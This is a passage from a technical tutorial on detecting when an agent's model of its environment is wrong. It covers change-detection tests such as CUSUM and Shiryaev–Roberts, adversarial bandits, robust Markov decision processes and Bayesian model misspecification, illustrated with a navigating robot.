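The gambler's wealth grows by multiplication, so it is easier to follow its logarithm, which grows by addition. If gravel cuts the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.4, each success adds ln(0.4/0.8) = −0.693 to the logarithm of his wealth, and each failure adds ln(0.6/0.2) = 1.099. On gravel, 40% of attempts succeed and 60% fail, so the average gain per attempt is

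0.4 × (−0.693) + 0.6 × 1.099 = 0.382.

This average is the *information number*. If p(x) is the model's probability for an outcome x and q(x) is the true one, the general formula is

I = Σ q(x) ln( q(x) / p(x) ),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. Mathematicians call this the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of q from p. It is zero if the model is right and positive otherwise, and its unit, with natural logarithms, is the *nat*. A gain of 0.382 nats multiplies the gambler's wealth by about 1.47.

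Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, convert this number into a waiting time with a result by the statistician Abraham Wald. Suppose someone adds up independent quantities with the same average and stops by a rule that uses only what they have seen so far. *Wald's identity* states that the average total at the end equals the average of one quantity times the average number of steps. If the gambler stops when his wealth reaches b, the total is roughly ln b, so

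I × (expected number of attempts) ≈ ln b, or expected number of attempts ≈ ln b / I.

For odds of 100 to 1 against the model, the estimate is ln 100/0.382 = 4.605/0.382, or about 12 attempts. The true average is nearer 13, because the wealth usually overshoots 100.

If the hazard is milder and cuts the chance of success only to 0.7, the information number is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.8) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.028 nats. The expected wait is then about 164 attempts, but the robot's plan allows only 30. After 30 attempts, a gambler who bets on exactly the right rate will typically have a little over twice his starting money, and the chance that he reaches 100 times his starting money at any point in those attempts is below 1%.

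| True chance of success | Nats per attempt | Attempts to reach 100 to 1 | Waypoints lost by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.028 | 164 | 16 |
| 0.6 | 0.105 | 44 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.223 | 21 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 0.382 | 12 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 0.832 | 6 | 3 |

For small shifts, the information number is roughly proportional to the square of the shift, so a hazard half as severe takes about four times as long to detect. If the plan is long enough, a mild hazard therefore causes more total loss before the robot detects it than a severe one does, as the last column shows. Veeravalli and Banerjee give an example of a small shift, in which the average of a bell-curve measurement rises by a tenth of a standard deviation. Nobody could see the change in a plot of the data, and the algorithm they use needs about 500 measurements to detect it.

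A better test would not detect the hazard much sooner. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, consider every test that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to α. As α shrinks, the chance that such a test detects a change in noticeably fewer than ln(1/α)/I steps falls to zero. Even if the robot accepted weaker evidence, with a threshold of 5 that allows false alarms in up to one in five plans, it would need about 57 attempts to detect the hazard if the true rate were 0.7. That hazard would reduce the expected number of waypoints from 24 to 21, and the plan would end long before the robot could detect it from successes and failures alone.

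### A test that can also clear the model

The gambler's test can reject the model but never accept it. In the 1940s Wald devised the *sequential probability ratio test*, which can do both. The robot first chooses α, its limit on the chance of rejecting a correct model, and β, its limit on the chance of accepting the model when there is gravel. After each attempt it updates the likelihood ratio and then does one of three things:

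- If the ratio has reached (1 − β)/α, it rejects the model.
- If the ratio has fallen to β/(1 − α), it accepts the model.
- Otherwise it makes another attempt.

With both limits at 1%, the thresholds are 99 and 1/99, and the error rates stay close to those limits. After ten attempts the robot's ratio is 45.6, which is between the thresholds, so it continues. The test takes about 12 attempts on average if there is gravel and about 13 if there is none, in which case the logarithm of the ratio falls by 0.335 per attempt. A test with a fixed number of attempts would need 30, the robot's whole plan, to keep both error rates at or below 1%.

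### When the hazard appears partway

Wald's test assumes that the gravel is either there from the start or never there. A robot that accepts its model after 13 attempts and stops checking will miss gravel that a truck spills at attempt 20. Letting the original gambler keep betting doesn't solve the problem, because he loses money while the model is right. After ten attempts with the predicted eight successes, he has 0.035 of his unit left. If gravel then appears, he needs about 21 more attempts to reach 100, but the plan has only 20 left.

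The British statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy in 1954. Whenever the gambler's wealth drops below 1, a new gambler with 1 unit replaces him. Old losses then can't delay the detection of a new hazard. Writing L for the likelihood ratio of the latest attempt (1/2 for a success, 3 for a failure), the rule is

new wealth = L × max(old wealth, 1).

Statisticians call this procedure *CUSUM*, for "cumulative sum", because they usually add logarithms instead of multiplying. The *Shiryaev–Roberts* procedure keeps all the gamblers instead. One more joins before every attempt with 1 unit, and the robot watches their combined wealth:

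new total = L × (old total + 1).

Albert Shiryaev's own procedure, from the early 1960s, is Bayesian. It requires a probability ρ that the change happens at any given step, if it hasn't happened already. It divides the total in the Shiryaev–Roberts rule by 1 − ρ at each step, and multiplying the result by ρ gives the odds that the change has occurred. The table applies all these methods to the robot's ten attempts, with ρ = 1% for Shiryaev's.

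| Attempt | Result | Single gambler | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts | Shiryaev's probability of a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| 2 | F | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | S | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3% |
| 4 | F | 2.3 | 4.5 | 11.3 | 10% |
| 5 | F | 6.8 | 13.5 | 36.8 | 28% |
| 6 | S | 3.4 | 6.8 | 18.9 | 16% |
| 7 | F | 10.1 | 20.3 | 59.6 | 39% |
| 8 | F | 30.4 | 60.8 | 181.9 | 66% |
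| 9 | S | 15.2 | 30.4 | 91.4 | 50% |
| 10 | F | 45.6 | 91.1 | 277.3 | 75% |

CUSUM ends at twice the single gambler's wealth because a new gambler took over after the first success. Shiryaev's 75% is much higher than the 32% from the earlier calculation because it gives gravel a 1% chance per attempt, which amounts to almost 10% over ten attempts. The earlier calculation gave gravel a 1% chance for the whole route.

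### The price of fewer false alarms

The new gamblers bring in new money, so Ville's inequality no longer limits the chance that one of them gets rich. Even on a correct model, CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm. Statisticians therefore measure false alarms by the *average run length*, the mean number of attempts before the first one. In Shiryaev–Roberts, one unit enters before each attempt and all the bets are fair if the model is correct, so the expected total at the alarm equals the expected number of attempts up to then. If the alarm requires a total of 1,000, the expected number of attempts is at least 1,000. CUSUM's figure is never higher than the Shiryaev–Roberts total, so the same threshold gives it the same guarantee. Within a single plan of 30 attempts, the chance of a false alarm is at most 30/1,000, or 3%, by a bound that Saha and Ramdas state for such detectors.

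CUSUM's average delay after the change is about ln(η)/I attempts, where η is the average number of attempts between false alarms. For η = 1,000 and the severe hazard, this is 6.908/0.382, or about 18 attempts. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds ln(10)/I attempts to the delay, which is about 6 for the severe hazard and 82 for the mild one.

*Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* (Banerjee, Liu and How, 2016) gives the corresponding formula for Shiryaev's procedure. If ζ is the allowed probability that the alarm comes before the change, the average delay approaches |ln ζ| / (I + |ln(1 − ρ)|) as ζ shrinks. For ζ = 1% and ρ = 1%, that comes to about 12 attempts. This figure is too low because the formula leaves out the evidence needed to overcome the low starting odds, which can nearly double the delay at these settings.

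No procedure is best by every measure of delay. Gary Lorden's 1971 measure takes the worst case over both the time of the change and everything the agent saw before it. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by that measure. Moshe Pollak's measure takes the average delay, given that no false alarm has occurred, and then the worst case over the time of the change only. Finding the optimal procedure for Pollak's measure has proved harder, and *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection* (2026) describes the exact solution for a finite false-alarm level as still unresolved in general. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of Lorden's work, reports a direct comparison in which CUSUM detected early changes faster than Shiryaev–Roberts but late ones more slowly.

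Minimising the average detection delay may be the wrong goal for an agent with a deadline. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) makes this point about changes that last only a limited time, where a late detection is as bad as none. If the robot meets gravel after attempt 15, it has 15 attempts left, but detection takes 18 on average, so it will often finish the plan before the alarm. Its designers would do better to maximise the chance of detection within the remaining attempts.

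The threshold can also depend on how much each of the two errors hurts performance. In *Controlling a Markov Decision Process with an Abrupt Change*, Dahlin, Bose and Veeravalli (2022) study an agent that switches from one policy to another when it detects a change. At each step the agent spends on the wrong policy, it loses the difference in performance between the two policies, measured in the old environment if it switched too early and in the new one if it switched too late. With some approximations, they prove that the best rule is again a threshold on the evidence, but the threshold varies with the agent's current state.

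### Why transitions usually tell more than rewards

So far the robot has recorded only whether it reached each waypoint, which is its reward. It could also record what happened on the way. Suppose its model predicts a clean arrival with probability 0.7, an arrival after wheel slip with probability 0.1 and a failure with probability 0.2. On mild gravel, the true probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The chance of success falls only from 0.8 to 0.7, as before, but the information number for all three outcomes is

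0.4 × ln(0.4/0.7) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.227.

The wait for odds of 100 to 1 drops from 164 attempts to about 20, which fits within the plan. A reward usually merges many outcomes into one value, and merging outcomes can never increase the information number. Banerjee and colleagues therefore run their detectors on the agent's *state transitions*, meaning which state follows which after each action. They recommend using rewards only if the rewards change and the transitions don't. They also show that the information number depends on the agent's policy, because some actions expose a change better than others.

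The order of the states matters as well as their frequency. Chen, Tang and Gupta (2022), in *Change Detection of Markov Kernels with Unknown Pre and Post Change Kernel*, point out that two environments can have different transition probabilities but the same long-run share of time in each state. Suppose the ground switches between wet and dry, and stays the same from one step to the next with probability 0.9 in the old environment and 0.5 in the new one. The robot spends half its time on wet ground in both, so a count of wet and dry steps would not reveal the change. The transitions provide about 0.51 nats of evidence per step, enough to reach 100 to 1 in about nine steps.

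### Detecting a fall in rewards

An agent may have to detect problems from its rewards alone, for instance if it has no explicit model of the transitions or can't observe the full state. Greenberg and Mannor (2021) designed a test for this situation in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. A trained agent with a fixed policy repeats a task in separate runs called *episodes*. The test is meant to detect as soon as possible when the agent's rewards start to deteriorate.

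Standard tests such as CUSUM assume that each reward is independent of the others. In HalfCheetah, a simulated task in which a two-legged robot must run as fast as it can, Greenberg and Mannor found correlations that lasted for hundreds of the 1,000 steps in an episode. If ten successive rewards always rise and fall together, they provide only as much evidence as one, but a test that treats them as independent would turn a likelihood ratio of 3 into 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. The usual solution is to treat the average reward of a whole episode as a single observation, but then the agent must wait for the episode to end, and very noisy steps count as much as reliable ones.

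Greenberg and Mannor instead use past episodes to estimate the average reward at each step and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each step's reward varies and how it correlates with the rewards at other steps. They then weight the rewards by 1ᵀΣ⁻¹, where 1 is a column of ones. Suppose an episode has two uncorrelated steps with standard deviations of 1 and 10, and both rewards fall by 1. The plain sum falls by 2, which is only 0.2 of its standard deviation. With weights of 1 and 0.01, the noisy step barely counts, and the weighted sum falls by about one standard deviation. Greenberg and Mannor prove that this weighting is optimal if all rewards fall by the same amount and follow a multivariate normal distribution. A second version allows for a fall at only some steps by focusing on those with the worst weighted results.

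They built artificial histories by stringing together whole past episodes drawn at random. Using whole episodes preserved the correlations within each one. They then set the alarm threshold so that 5% of these histories raised an alarm. In practice, the false alarm rate stayed close to 5% per 30 or 50 episodes, depending on the task.

They tested the method on HalfCheetah, on Pendulum, where the agent must keep a pole upright, and on Humanoid, where a simulated person must walk without falling. After training an agent for each task, they changed the environment and ran 100 trials of each change. In all three tasks, their tests detected every increase in control cost (the penalty for using the motors), usually within a few episodes. Standard tests did very poorly on the same changes. A test of the plain average missed the deterioration in Pendulum even when the control cost tripled. In some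 HalfCheetah scenarios, the standard tests did better with the first 100 steps of one episode than with ten full episodes, because the later steps were noisier and hid the deterioration.

The weighting can also make changes harder to detect. In Pendulum, rewards at some steps vary up to 100,000 times as much as at others, so a few steps receive nearly all the weight. When Greenberg and Mannor lengthened the pole, rewards fell overall but rose slightly at those steps, and both weighted tests had trouble detecting the change. A combination of the plain average, a standard multivariate test and the partial version handled every change they tried and was never much worse than the best of the three. The method also needs a set of normal episodes, which a robot won't have for a route it has never driven. In HalfCheetah, 300 episodes gave reasonable results.

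### When the agent doesn't know what change to expect

Page's and Shiryaev's procedures need the probabilities that will hold after the change. Gamblers who bet on the wrong alternative can lose money even when the model is false, and those who bet on 0.4 tend to lose whenever the true rate is above about 0.61. Banerjee and colleagues suggest computing the likelihood ratio for every change above some minimum size and every recent starting time, and using the largest. This *generalised likelihood ratio* adapts to the hazard, but it takes a lot of computation, so agents usually limit it to a window of recent steps. The best window length depends on the size of the change, which the agent doesn't know.

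*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) extends the gamblers' method to cases where the agent can't write down exact probabilities for either period. An *e-detector* is any running total whose expected value, if nothing has changed, is at most the expected number of steps so far at any time the agent might stop. The Shiryaev–Roberts total is an example. An average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so the method of mixtures works here too, with the same guarantee on the average run length.

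Their example is the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team that was losing heavily in 2010–11. They assumed only that the team's average margin was at first −1 point per game or worse and that no margin would exceed 80 points, and they looked for a rise in the average to above +1. With a threshold of 1,000, the detector raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season, LeBron James's first after returning to the team.

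Shin and colleagues still had to specify in advance which averages counted as normal and which as changed. Saha and Ramdas remove this requirement. For every probability distribution that might have held throughout, they set up a separate Shiryaev–Roberts group of gamblers to bet against it, and track the poorest group. The alarm sounds only when even the best explanation without a change no longer fits the data. In a simulation with 500 measurements before the change and a threshold of 1,000, they raised the average of a bell curve by one standard deviation. The formula ln(1,000)/I gives 13.8 measurements, while their detector took 17.3 on average and an earlier method took 28.5. For a rise of two standard deviations, the figures were 3.5, 5.2 and 6.3.

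This flexibility makes an early change harder to detect, because the agent has had little time to learn what is normal. Saha and Ramdas prove an upper limit on the chance of ever detecting such a change. Suppose the robot had no model and had to learn its usual success rate on the route, with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. If severe gravel began after three attempts, the robot would have at most a 37% chance of ever detecting it. If the gravel had been there from the start, the robot would take a success rate of 0.4 as normal.

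## What if an opponent chooses the bad outcomes?

In the calculations so far, a hazard lowered the robot's chance of success. An opponent who chooses which attempts fail can ruin the plan even if the overall success rate is exactly what the model predicts.

Suppose ten of the 30 waypoints are worth 5 units each and the other 20 are worth 1. With a 0.8 chance of success at each, the plan's expected value is 0.8 × 70 = 56. The robot finishes with six failures, as the model predicted, but all six fall on the valuable waypoints, so it collects only 4 × 5 + 20 = 40. Six failures can fall among 30 attempts in 593,775 ways, and 210 of these put them all on the valuable ten. Under the model, every arrangement is equally likely, so this would happen by chance in about one of every 2,800 runs with six failures.

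### Which bets expose the pattern

The gambler who bets on gravel everywhere would lose nearly all his money on this record, and betting on any other fixed success rate wouldn't make him a profit either. The robot succeeded in 24 of 30 attempts, which is exactly the model's rate of 0.8, so no other fixed rate makes the record more probable. CUSUM, which detects failures bunched in time, can also miss the pattern. If every third waypoint is valuable and the opponent blocks six consecutive valuable ones, two successes separate each failure from the next, and the CUSUM figure never rises above 3.

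To profit, the gambler must bet differently on the valuable waypoints.

| Success rate the gambler bets on | Final wealth |
|---|---|
| 0.4 on every attempt | 0.00004 |
| 0.4 at valuable waypoints, no bets elsewhere | 45.6 |
| 0.4 at valuable waypoints, 0.95 elsewhere | about 1,420 |

The second gambler ends with 45.6 because he bets on four successes and six failures, the same counts as in the robot's original ten attempts. The third also profits because the opponent neglects the less valuable waypoints. Both must choose their bets before the plan starts, as with any fair test. The robot's designers have good reason to single out the valuable waypoints in advance, because an opponent who wants to hurt the plan would attack there.

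An opponent who knows the gambler's bets can always keep him from getting richer, because the bets are fair and so every attempt has at least one outcome that leaves him no richer. But when the gambler bets on failure at a valuable waypoint, he loses money if the robot succeeds there, which is what the robot wants. The test therefore limits the damage even when the opponent knows how it works. For example, if the robot raises an alarm when the second gambler's wealth reaches 100, the opponent can block six of the ten valuable waypoints without setting it off. Blocking seven would bring the wealth to 3⁷/2³, or about 273.

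### Testing for chance, then switching

Computer scientists study how an agent can guard against an opponent and still benefit when outcomes are merely random. Their simplest setting is the *multi-armed bandit*, named after slot machines. In each of n rounds, an agent picks one of K machines, or *arms*, and sees only that arm's reward. In a *stochastic* bandit, each arm's rewards are independent draws from a fixed distribution, while in an *adversarial* bandit, an opponent may set the rewards in any way. The agent's *regret* is the total reward of the best single arm minus the agent's total reward.

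UCB1, a standard algorithm for stochastic bandits, plays the arm whose average reward could plausibly be the highest. Its regret grows only as ln n when rewards are random, but an opponent can make it grow in proportion to n. Exp3 picks arms at random and favours those that have given high rewards. It limits regret to about √n against an opponent, but the original version also has regret of about √n when rewards are random. Over a million rounds, ln n is about 14 and √n is 1,000, so using Exp3 when there is no opponent adds a lot of regret.

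Bubeck and Slivkins (2012), in *The best of both worlds*, designed an algorithm called SAO that initially assumes rewards are random and switches strategy if they stop looking random. With two arms, it first picks between them with equal probability until one looks clearly better. It then mostly plays that arm but keeps sampling the other, less and less often. If the first phase lasted 1,000 rounds, the algorithm tries the weaker arm with probability 5% by round 10,000. After each round, it checks that the better arm is still ahead by about as much as before, and that two estimates of each arm's average reward agree. If any check fails, it switches permanently to a version of Exp3.

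The first estimate is the plain average of the rewards the agent saw. The second divides each reward by the probability with which the agent picked the arm, to estimate the average reward if the agent had picked that arm in every round. Suppose an arm gives a reward of 1 in each of the first 100 rounds, when the agent picks it half the time, and 0 in the next 900, when the agent picks it 5% of the time. The agent picks it about 95 times, so the first estimate is 50/95 = 0.53. In the second estimate, each of the 50 rewards counts double, for a total of 100 over 1,000 rounds and an average of 0.10. The two estimates would be similar if the rewards were random, so a gap this large shows that the arm's rewards changed.

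The checks have to be strict enough that an opponent who passes them can't do much harm, but loose enough that random rewards pass despite the few samples from the weaker arm. Bubeck and Slivkins proved that checks can meet both requirements. When rewards are random, SAO's expected regret is at most of order (K/Δ) log² n log K, where Δ is the gap between the average rewards of the best arm and the next best. Against an opponent, it is at most of order √(nK) log^{3/2} n log K. They describe the algorithm as a proof of concept that needs more work before practical use.

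### Some places random, others hostile

A robot's actions also change where it is, which a bandit leaves out. The usual model for this is a *Markov decision process*, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. In *Reinforcement Learning in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Lim, Xu and Mannor extend the idea of testing to such environments. They assume that an opponent controls what happens after some combinations of state and action, while the outcomes of the rest are random with fixed probabilities. The agent doesn't know which are which, only a set of probabilities from which the opponent must choose.

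They first show how an agent that treats everything as random can go wrong. Suppose, with numbers chosen to fit their conditions, that a safe route yields 5 per step. A second route goes to junction X, which leads either to good ground yielding 6 or to junction Y. A third route goes straight to Y, which leads either to the good ground or to bad ground yielding 2.5. At first the opponent sends both risky routes to the good ground, and the agent spends 1,000 steps on each at 6 per step. Then the opponent sends the second route through both junctions to the bad ground for 1,000 steps.

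The agent has now seen Y lead to good ground half the time, so it values Y at (6 + 2.5)/2 = 4.25. It has seen X lead half the time to good ground and half the time to Y, so it values X at (6 + 4.25)/2 = 5.125. That is still more than the safe route's 5, so the agent carries on, although the second route has averaged only 4.25 per step. It has collected 14,500 in total, while the safe route would have yielded 15,000. The agent's frequencies for each junction are accurate, but it wrongly treats the junctions as independent when the opponent makes them turn bad together.

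Lim and colleagues' algorithm, OLRM, begins by treating every state and action as random and choosing an optimistic plan. Each time it takes an action, it compares the value of the state it reached with the value it expected to reach. These differences are the surprises into which an earlier section split the robot's shortfall. If, after n visits to the same state and action, the total shortfall exceeds

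5H √( nS ln(4SAHτ²/δ) ),

OLRM marks that combination as hostile, then computes a new plan that assumes the worst outcome after every marked combination and stays optimistic about the others. Here H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions, τ the number of steps taken so far and δ the allowed chance of error.

The check reacts only to losses. An opponent who sends the robot to good places in a suspiciously regular order will pass, and Lim and colleagues accept this, citing the saying "if it is not broke, don't fix it". They measure regret against the *minimax policy*, which does best when the opponent always chooses the worst outcomes for the robot. Over N episodes, OLRM's regret is at most about S H^{3/2} √(AN), ignoring logarithmic factors, which matches the bound for a fully random environment.

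This guarantee is for agents that can repeat a task many times. A single visit can fall short by at most H, so the check cannot fail until n exceeds 25S ln(4SAHτ²/δ). With 30 states, two actions, 30 steps per episode and a 1% chance of error, that takes at least 25,000 visits to the same state and action. A robot with one plan of 30 attempts would never mark anything as hostile. *Online Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* (2017) points out another limit, that the agent knows in advance what the worst outcomes are. If every state is hostile, it has nothing to learn and only has to plan.

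Comparing the agent with the minimax policy also sets a fairly low standard, because the agent need not take advantage of an opponent who doesn't choose the worst outcomes. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) uses a higher standard, the best fixed policy in hindsight. In its setting, an opponent controls what happens at Λ fixed steps of each episode. If those steps are consecutive and the agent knows which they are, its regret is at most about H√(N(SA)^{Λ+1}). With ten states and two actions, each additional step the opponent controls multiplies this bound by √20, or about 4.5. If the opponent controls every step, the agent cannot avoid regret that grows exponentially with the length of the episode. An agent that doesn't know which steps the opponent controls can still learn, but its regret grows as N^{2/3}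 instead of √N. Over a million episodes, that factor is 10,000 instead of 1,000.

### One rule for both cases

SAO's regret on random rewards grows as log² n, while UCB1's grows as log n. *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* (Auer and Chiang, 2016) proves that protection against an opponent who reacts to the agent requires this larger regret. Suppose arm 1 always pays 1/2 and arm 2 pays 3/8 on average. An agent whose regret grows more slowly than log² n can't try arm 2 often, so a long run must contain a long stretch in which it hardly tries arm 2. At the start of that stretch, the opponent raises arm 2's average to 5/8. With a small but significant probability, the agent's few samples don't reveal the change, and it stays on arm 1 and loses heavily. In the other runs, the agent notices and could gain from arm 2, but the opponent lowers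 the average again as soon as the agent has tried it a few times. The agent's expected regret against this opponent therefore grows almost in proportion to n.

This result depends on the measure of regret. *Expected regret* compares the agent with whichever arm turned out best in each run, while *pseudo-regret* compares it with the arm that is best on average. If two arms each pay 1 when a fair coin lands heads, every strategy has zero pseudo-regret. But over 100 rounds, the luckier arm collects on average about 2.8 more than any strategy does, and that difference is the expected regret. Auer and Chiang found an algorithm with near-optimal pseudo-regret in both cases. Because it rarely samples weak arms, each of its tests for an opponent is unreliable, and it switches only after a number of positive tests proportional to log n.

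Zimmert and Seldin (2018) showed in *Tsallis-INF* that an agent can do this without a test or switch. Their algorithm estimates each arm's total loss and picks arms at random. An arm's probability falls roughly with the square of the gap between its estimated total loss and the lowest one. If an arm loses Δ more per round than the best arm, the gap is about Δt after t rounds, and the algorithm picks that arm with probability of about 1/(Δ²t). Each pick adds an extra loss of Δ on average, so the total extra loss over n rounds is about (1/Δ)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), or roughly ln n/Δ. If an opponent keeps the arms' total losses close together, their probabilities also stay close, and the agent remains hard to predict.

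Zimmert and Seldin proved that the pseudo-regret of Tsallis-INF is at most of order Σ log n/Δᵢ, summed over the weaker arms, when rewards are random, and at most of order √(Kn) when an opponent chooses them. Apart from constant factors, no algorithm can do better in either case. The agent doesn't need to know how long the task will last. In their experiments with random rewards, Tsallis-INF was only slightly worse than Thompson sampling, a Bayesian method that picks each arm with the probability that it is the best. In some adversarial environments they designed, the regret of Thompson sampling and UCB1 grew almost in proportion to n, while Tsallis-INF's grew only logarithmically.

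Auer and Chiang's limit on expected regret still applies. Low regret also means only that no single arm would have done much better, so an agent can have low regret and still do badly if an opponent makes every arm bad. Because the agent behaves the same way with or without an opponent, it never finds out whether it had bad luck or an opponent, which it may need to know to decide whether to abandon the plan.

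*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of simple test environments, includes one for this problem called "friend or foe". An agent enters one of three rooms, each with two boxes, and must choose the box that holds a reward. In the first room, the reward's position is random. In the second, a friend predicts the agent's next choice from its past choices and puts the reward there. In the third, a foe makes the same prediction and puts the reward in the box the agent is less likely to choose. The agent should stick to one box with the friend and choose unpredictably with the foe, because the foe can exploit any fixed habit.

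Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each room. A2C learned to choose at random and did almost as well as possible in all three. Rainbow did well with the friend and usually in the random room. With the foe, it learned to walk into a wall until one of the random moves included in its training pushed it left or right. This worked until the training schedule had reduced random moves to 1% of steps, which made Rainbow's choices almost predictable. Each agent trained in only one room and had no memory of earlier episodes, so these results show whether each algorithm could learn a suitable habit, but not whether it could recognise an opponent.

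### Planning for the worst case

An agent can also plan against an opponent from the outset. In a *robust Markov decision process*, a framework that *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited* (2021) credits to Nilim and El Ghaoui and to Iyengar, the agent has a set U of models instead of one. It chooses the policy π that solves

max over π of ( min over p in U of E_{π,p}[total value] ),

which means that it assumes the worst model in the set for each policy and picks the policy with the best result.

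Suppose the robot has 20 attempts left, and each success gains it one waypoint. It expects a success rate of 0.8 on its present route but allows for anything from 0.4 to 0.9. On a road, it expects a rate of 0.6, give or take 0.05. The present route has the higher expected value, at 16 waypoints to the road's 12. But its worst case is 8 waypoints and the road's is 11, so under the robust rule the robot takes the road.

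The usual objection to this rule is that it is too cautious. If the model was right, the robot has given up four waypoints to guard against gravel that wasn't there. The caution grows with the set, and if U contained every possible environment, both routes would have a worst case of zero and the rule couldn't choose between them. Making the problem tractable can add more caution. Xu (2018) notes in *Practicable Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the problem is generally intractable unless the set is *rectangular*, meaning that the opponent chooses the probabilities for each state and action separately. Suppose the robot knows that gravel can cover at most five of the 20 attempts. The true worst case is 15 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.4 = 14, so the present route beats the road. A rectangular set with a separate entry for each waypoint can't express this limit, so the robot would plan for gravel at all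 20.

Defenders reply that the set is at fault. Lim and colleagues' algorithm protects the agent only where it has seen unexpected losses. In *Reinforcement learning in robust markov decision processes*, Lim, Xu and Mannor (2016) claim that this adaptation comes at "virtually no extra cost". Xu describes a version that also learns how powerful the opponent is, starting with the smallest set and enlarging it only when the results are worse than that set allows. He also says that the agent can't identify exactly which states are hostile, because an opponent may behave well for as long as it likes.

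*Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, builds worst-case reasoning into the agent's beliefs. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is a single probability distribution over what the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of distributions, and an imaginary opponent called Murphy picks the worst one for the agent's policy. For example, a robot could believe that its success rate on firm ground is 0.8 and have no opinion about gravel. It can then count on that rate on firm ground, even if its results on gravel follow no pattern it could describe. Kosoy and Appel developed the theory partly for agents whose hypotheses don't include the true environment, which the next section covers.

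The theory also changes how an agent reacts to a warning. Suppose the robot may see loose stones. If it sees none, it gains 5. If it sees some, it can take a detour and gain 4, or drive on. In environment A, stones appear 90% of the time and driving on gains 10. In environment B, they appear 10% of the time and driving on gains nothing.

| Policy if stones appear | Value in A | Value in B | Murphy's choice |
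|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Take the detour | 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 4.1 | 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.9 | 4.1 |

Before setting out, the robot should plan to drive on, because 4.5 is more than 4.1. But if it sees stones and then considers only what can happen next, it would abandon this plan, because driving on could gain nothing while the detour is sure to gain 4. An infra-Bayesian update prevents this reversal. For each environment, the robot remembers how probable the stones were and how much value it expected from the case in which they didn't appear. Murphy therefore still has to choose between the totals in the table, and the robot drives on.

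### How strong an opponent should the agent imagine?

The rule so far lets the opponent pick anything inside the set and nothing outside it. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics* (2025) contrasts this hard limit with a penalty that grows as the opponent moves away from the agent's model. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent used such a penalty to bring *robust control*, an engineering method for steering systems with imperfect models, into economics. Their agent solves

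max over π of min over q of ( E_{π,q}[total value] + θ × I(q, p) ),

where p is the agent's model, q is the opponent's distortion of it, and I(q, p) is the information number for the whole plan. The opponent wants to make the sum small, so it distorts the model only where the damage is worth the penalty. Because the penalty is based on the information number, the opponent pays in proportion to how detectable it is. A low θ makes distortion cheap, and a very high θ brings the agent back to ordinary expected value.

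For an attempt worth v, the opponent's best choice multiplies the odds of success by e^{−v/θ}. The robot's model gives odds of 4 to 1, or a 0.8 chance of success. With θ = 5, the opponent reduces that chance to 0.77 at waypoints worth 1 and to 0.60 at waypoints worth 5. The robot therefore prepares for attacks on its most valuable waypoints, like the one at the start of this section.

To choose θ, Hansen and Sargent ask how well the agent could tell the distorted model from its own with the data it has. Suppose each model has probability 1/2 of being the correct one, and a statistician picks the one with the higher likelihood. The *detection-error probability* is the chance of picking the wrong model. It is 50% if the models are identical and falls towards zero as they become easier to distinguish. The table shows this probability for attempts worth 1 each.

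| θ | Opponent's success rate | Detection error, 10 attempts | Detection error, 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.86 | 0.7 | 35% | 26% |
| 1.02 | 0.6 | 24% | 11% |
| 0.72 | 0.5 | 15% | 4% |
| 0.56 | 0.4 | 9% | 1% |

If the agent considers only opponents with a detection-error probability of at least 10%, it rules out those it would probably have noticed already. It can rule out more of them as its record grows, so it becomes less cautious. Of the four opponents in the table, the worst that remains has a success rate of 0.5 after ten attempts and 0.6 after 30. In the choice between routes, a robot with ten attempts on record would value its present route at 20 × 0.5 = 10 in the worst case and take the road, which is worth 11. With 30 attempts, the worst case would be 20 × 0.6 = 12, so the robot would stay on its route.

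The 10% limit is a convention, like the thresholds for p-values. The calculation also uses only the length of the record, so a robot with ten straight failures would get the same figures as one with ten successes. A robot still needs a separate test of whether its record fits the model.

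## Why can an agent that updates correctly still miss that its model is wrong?

A Bayesian agent need not rely on a single model. It can consider several hypotheses and let the evidence shift its belief among them. Suppose the robot considers two success rates, 0.8 for firm ground and 0.7 for slightly softer ground, and starts with a probability of 1/2 on each. The true rate is 0.4, and the robot reaches 12 waypoints in 30 attempts. The likelihood ratio in favour of 0.7 is

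(0.7/0.8)¹² × (0.3/0.2)¹⁸ ≈ 298.

The robot is now 99.7% sure that its success rate is 0.7, although that rate predicted 21 successes.

| Success rate | Expected successes in 30 | Chance of 12 or fewer | Robot's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 24 | 1 in 540,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.7 | 21 | 1 in 1,600 | 99.7% |
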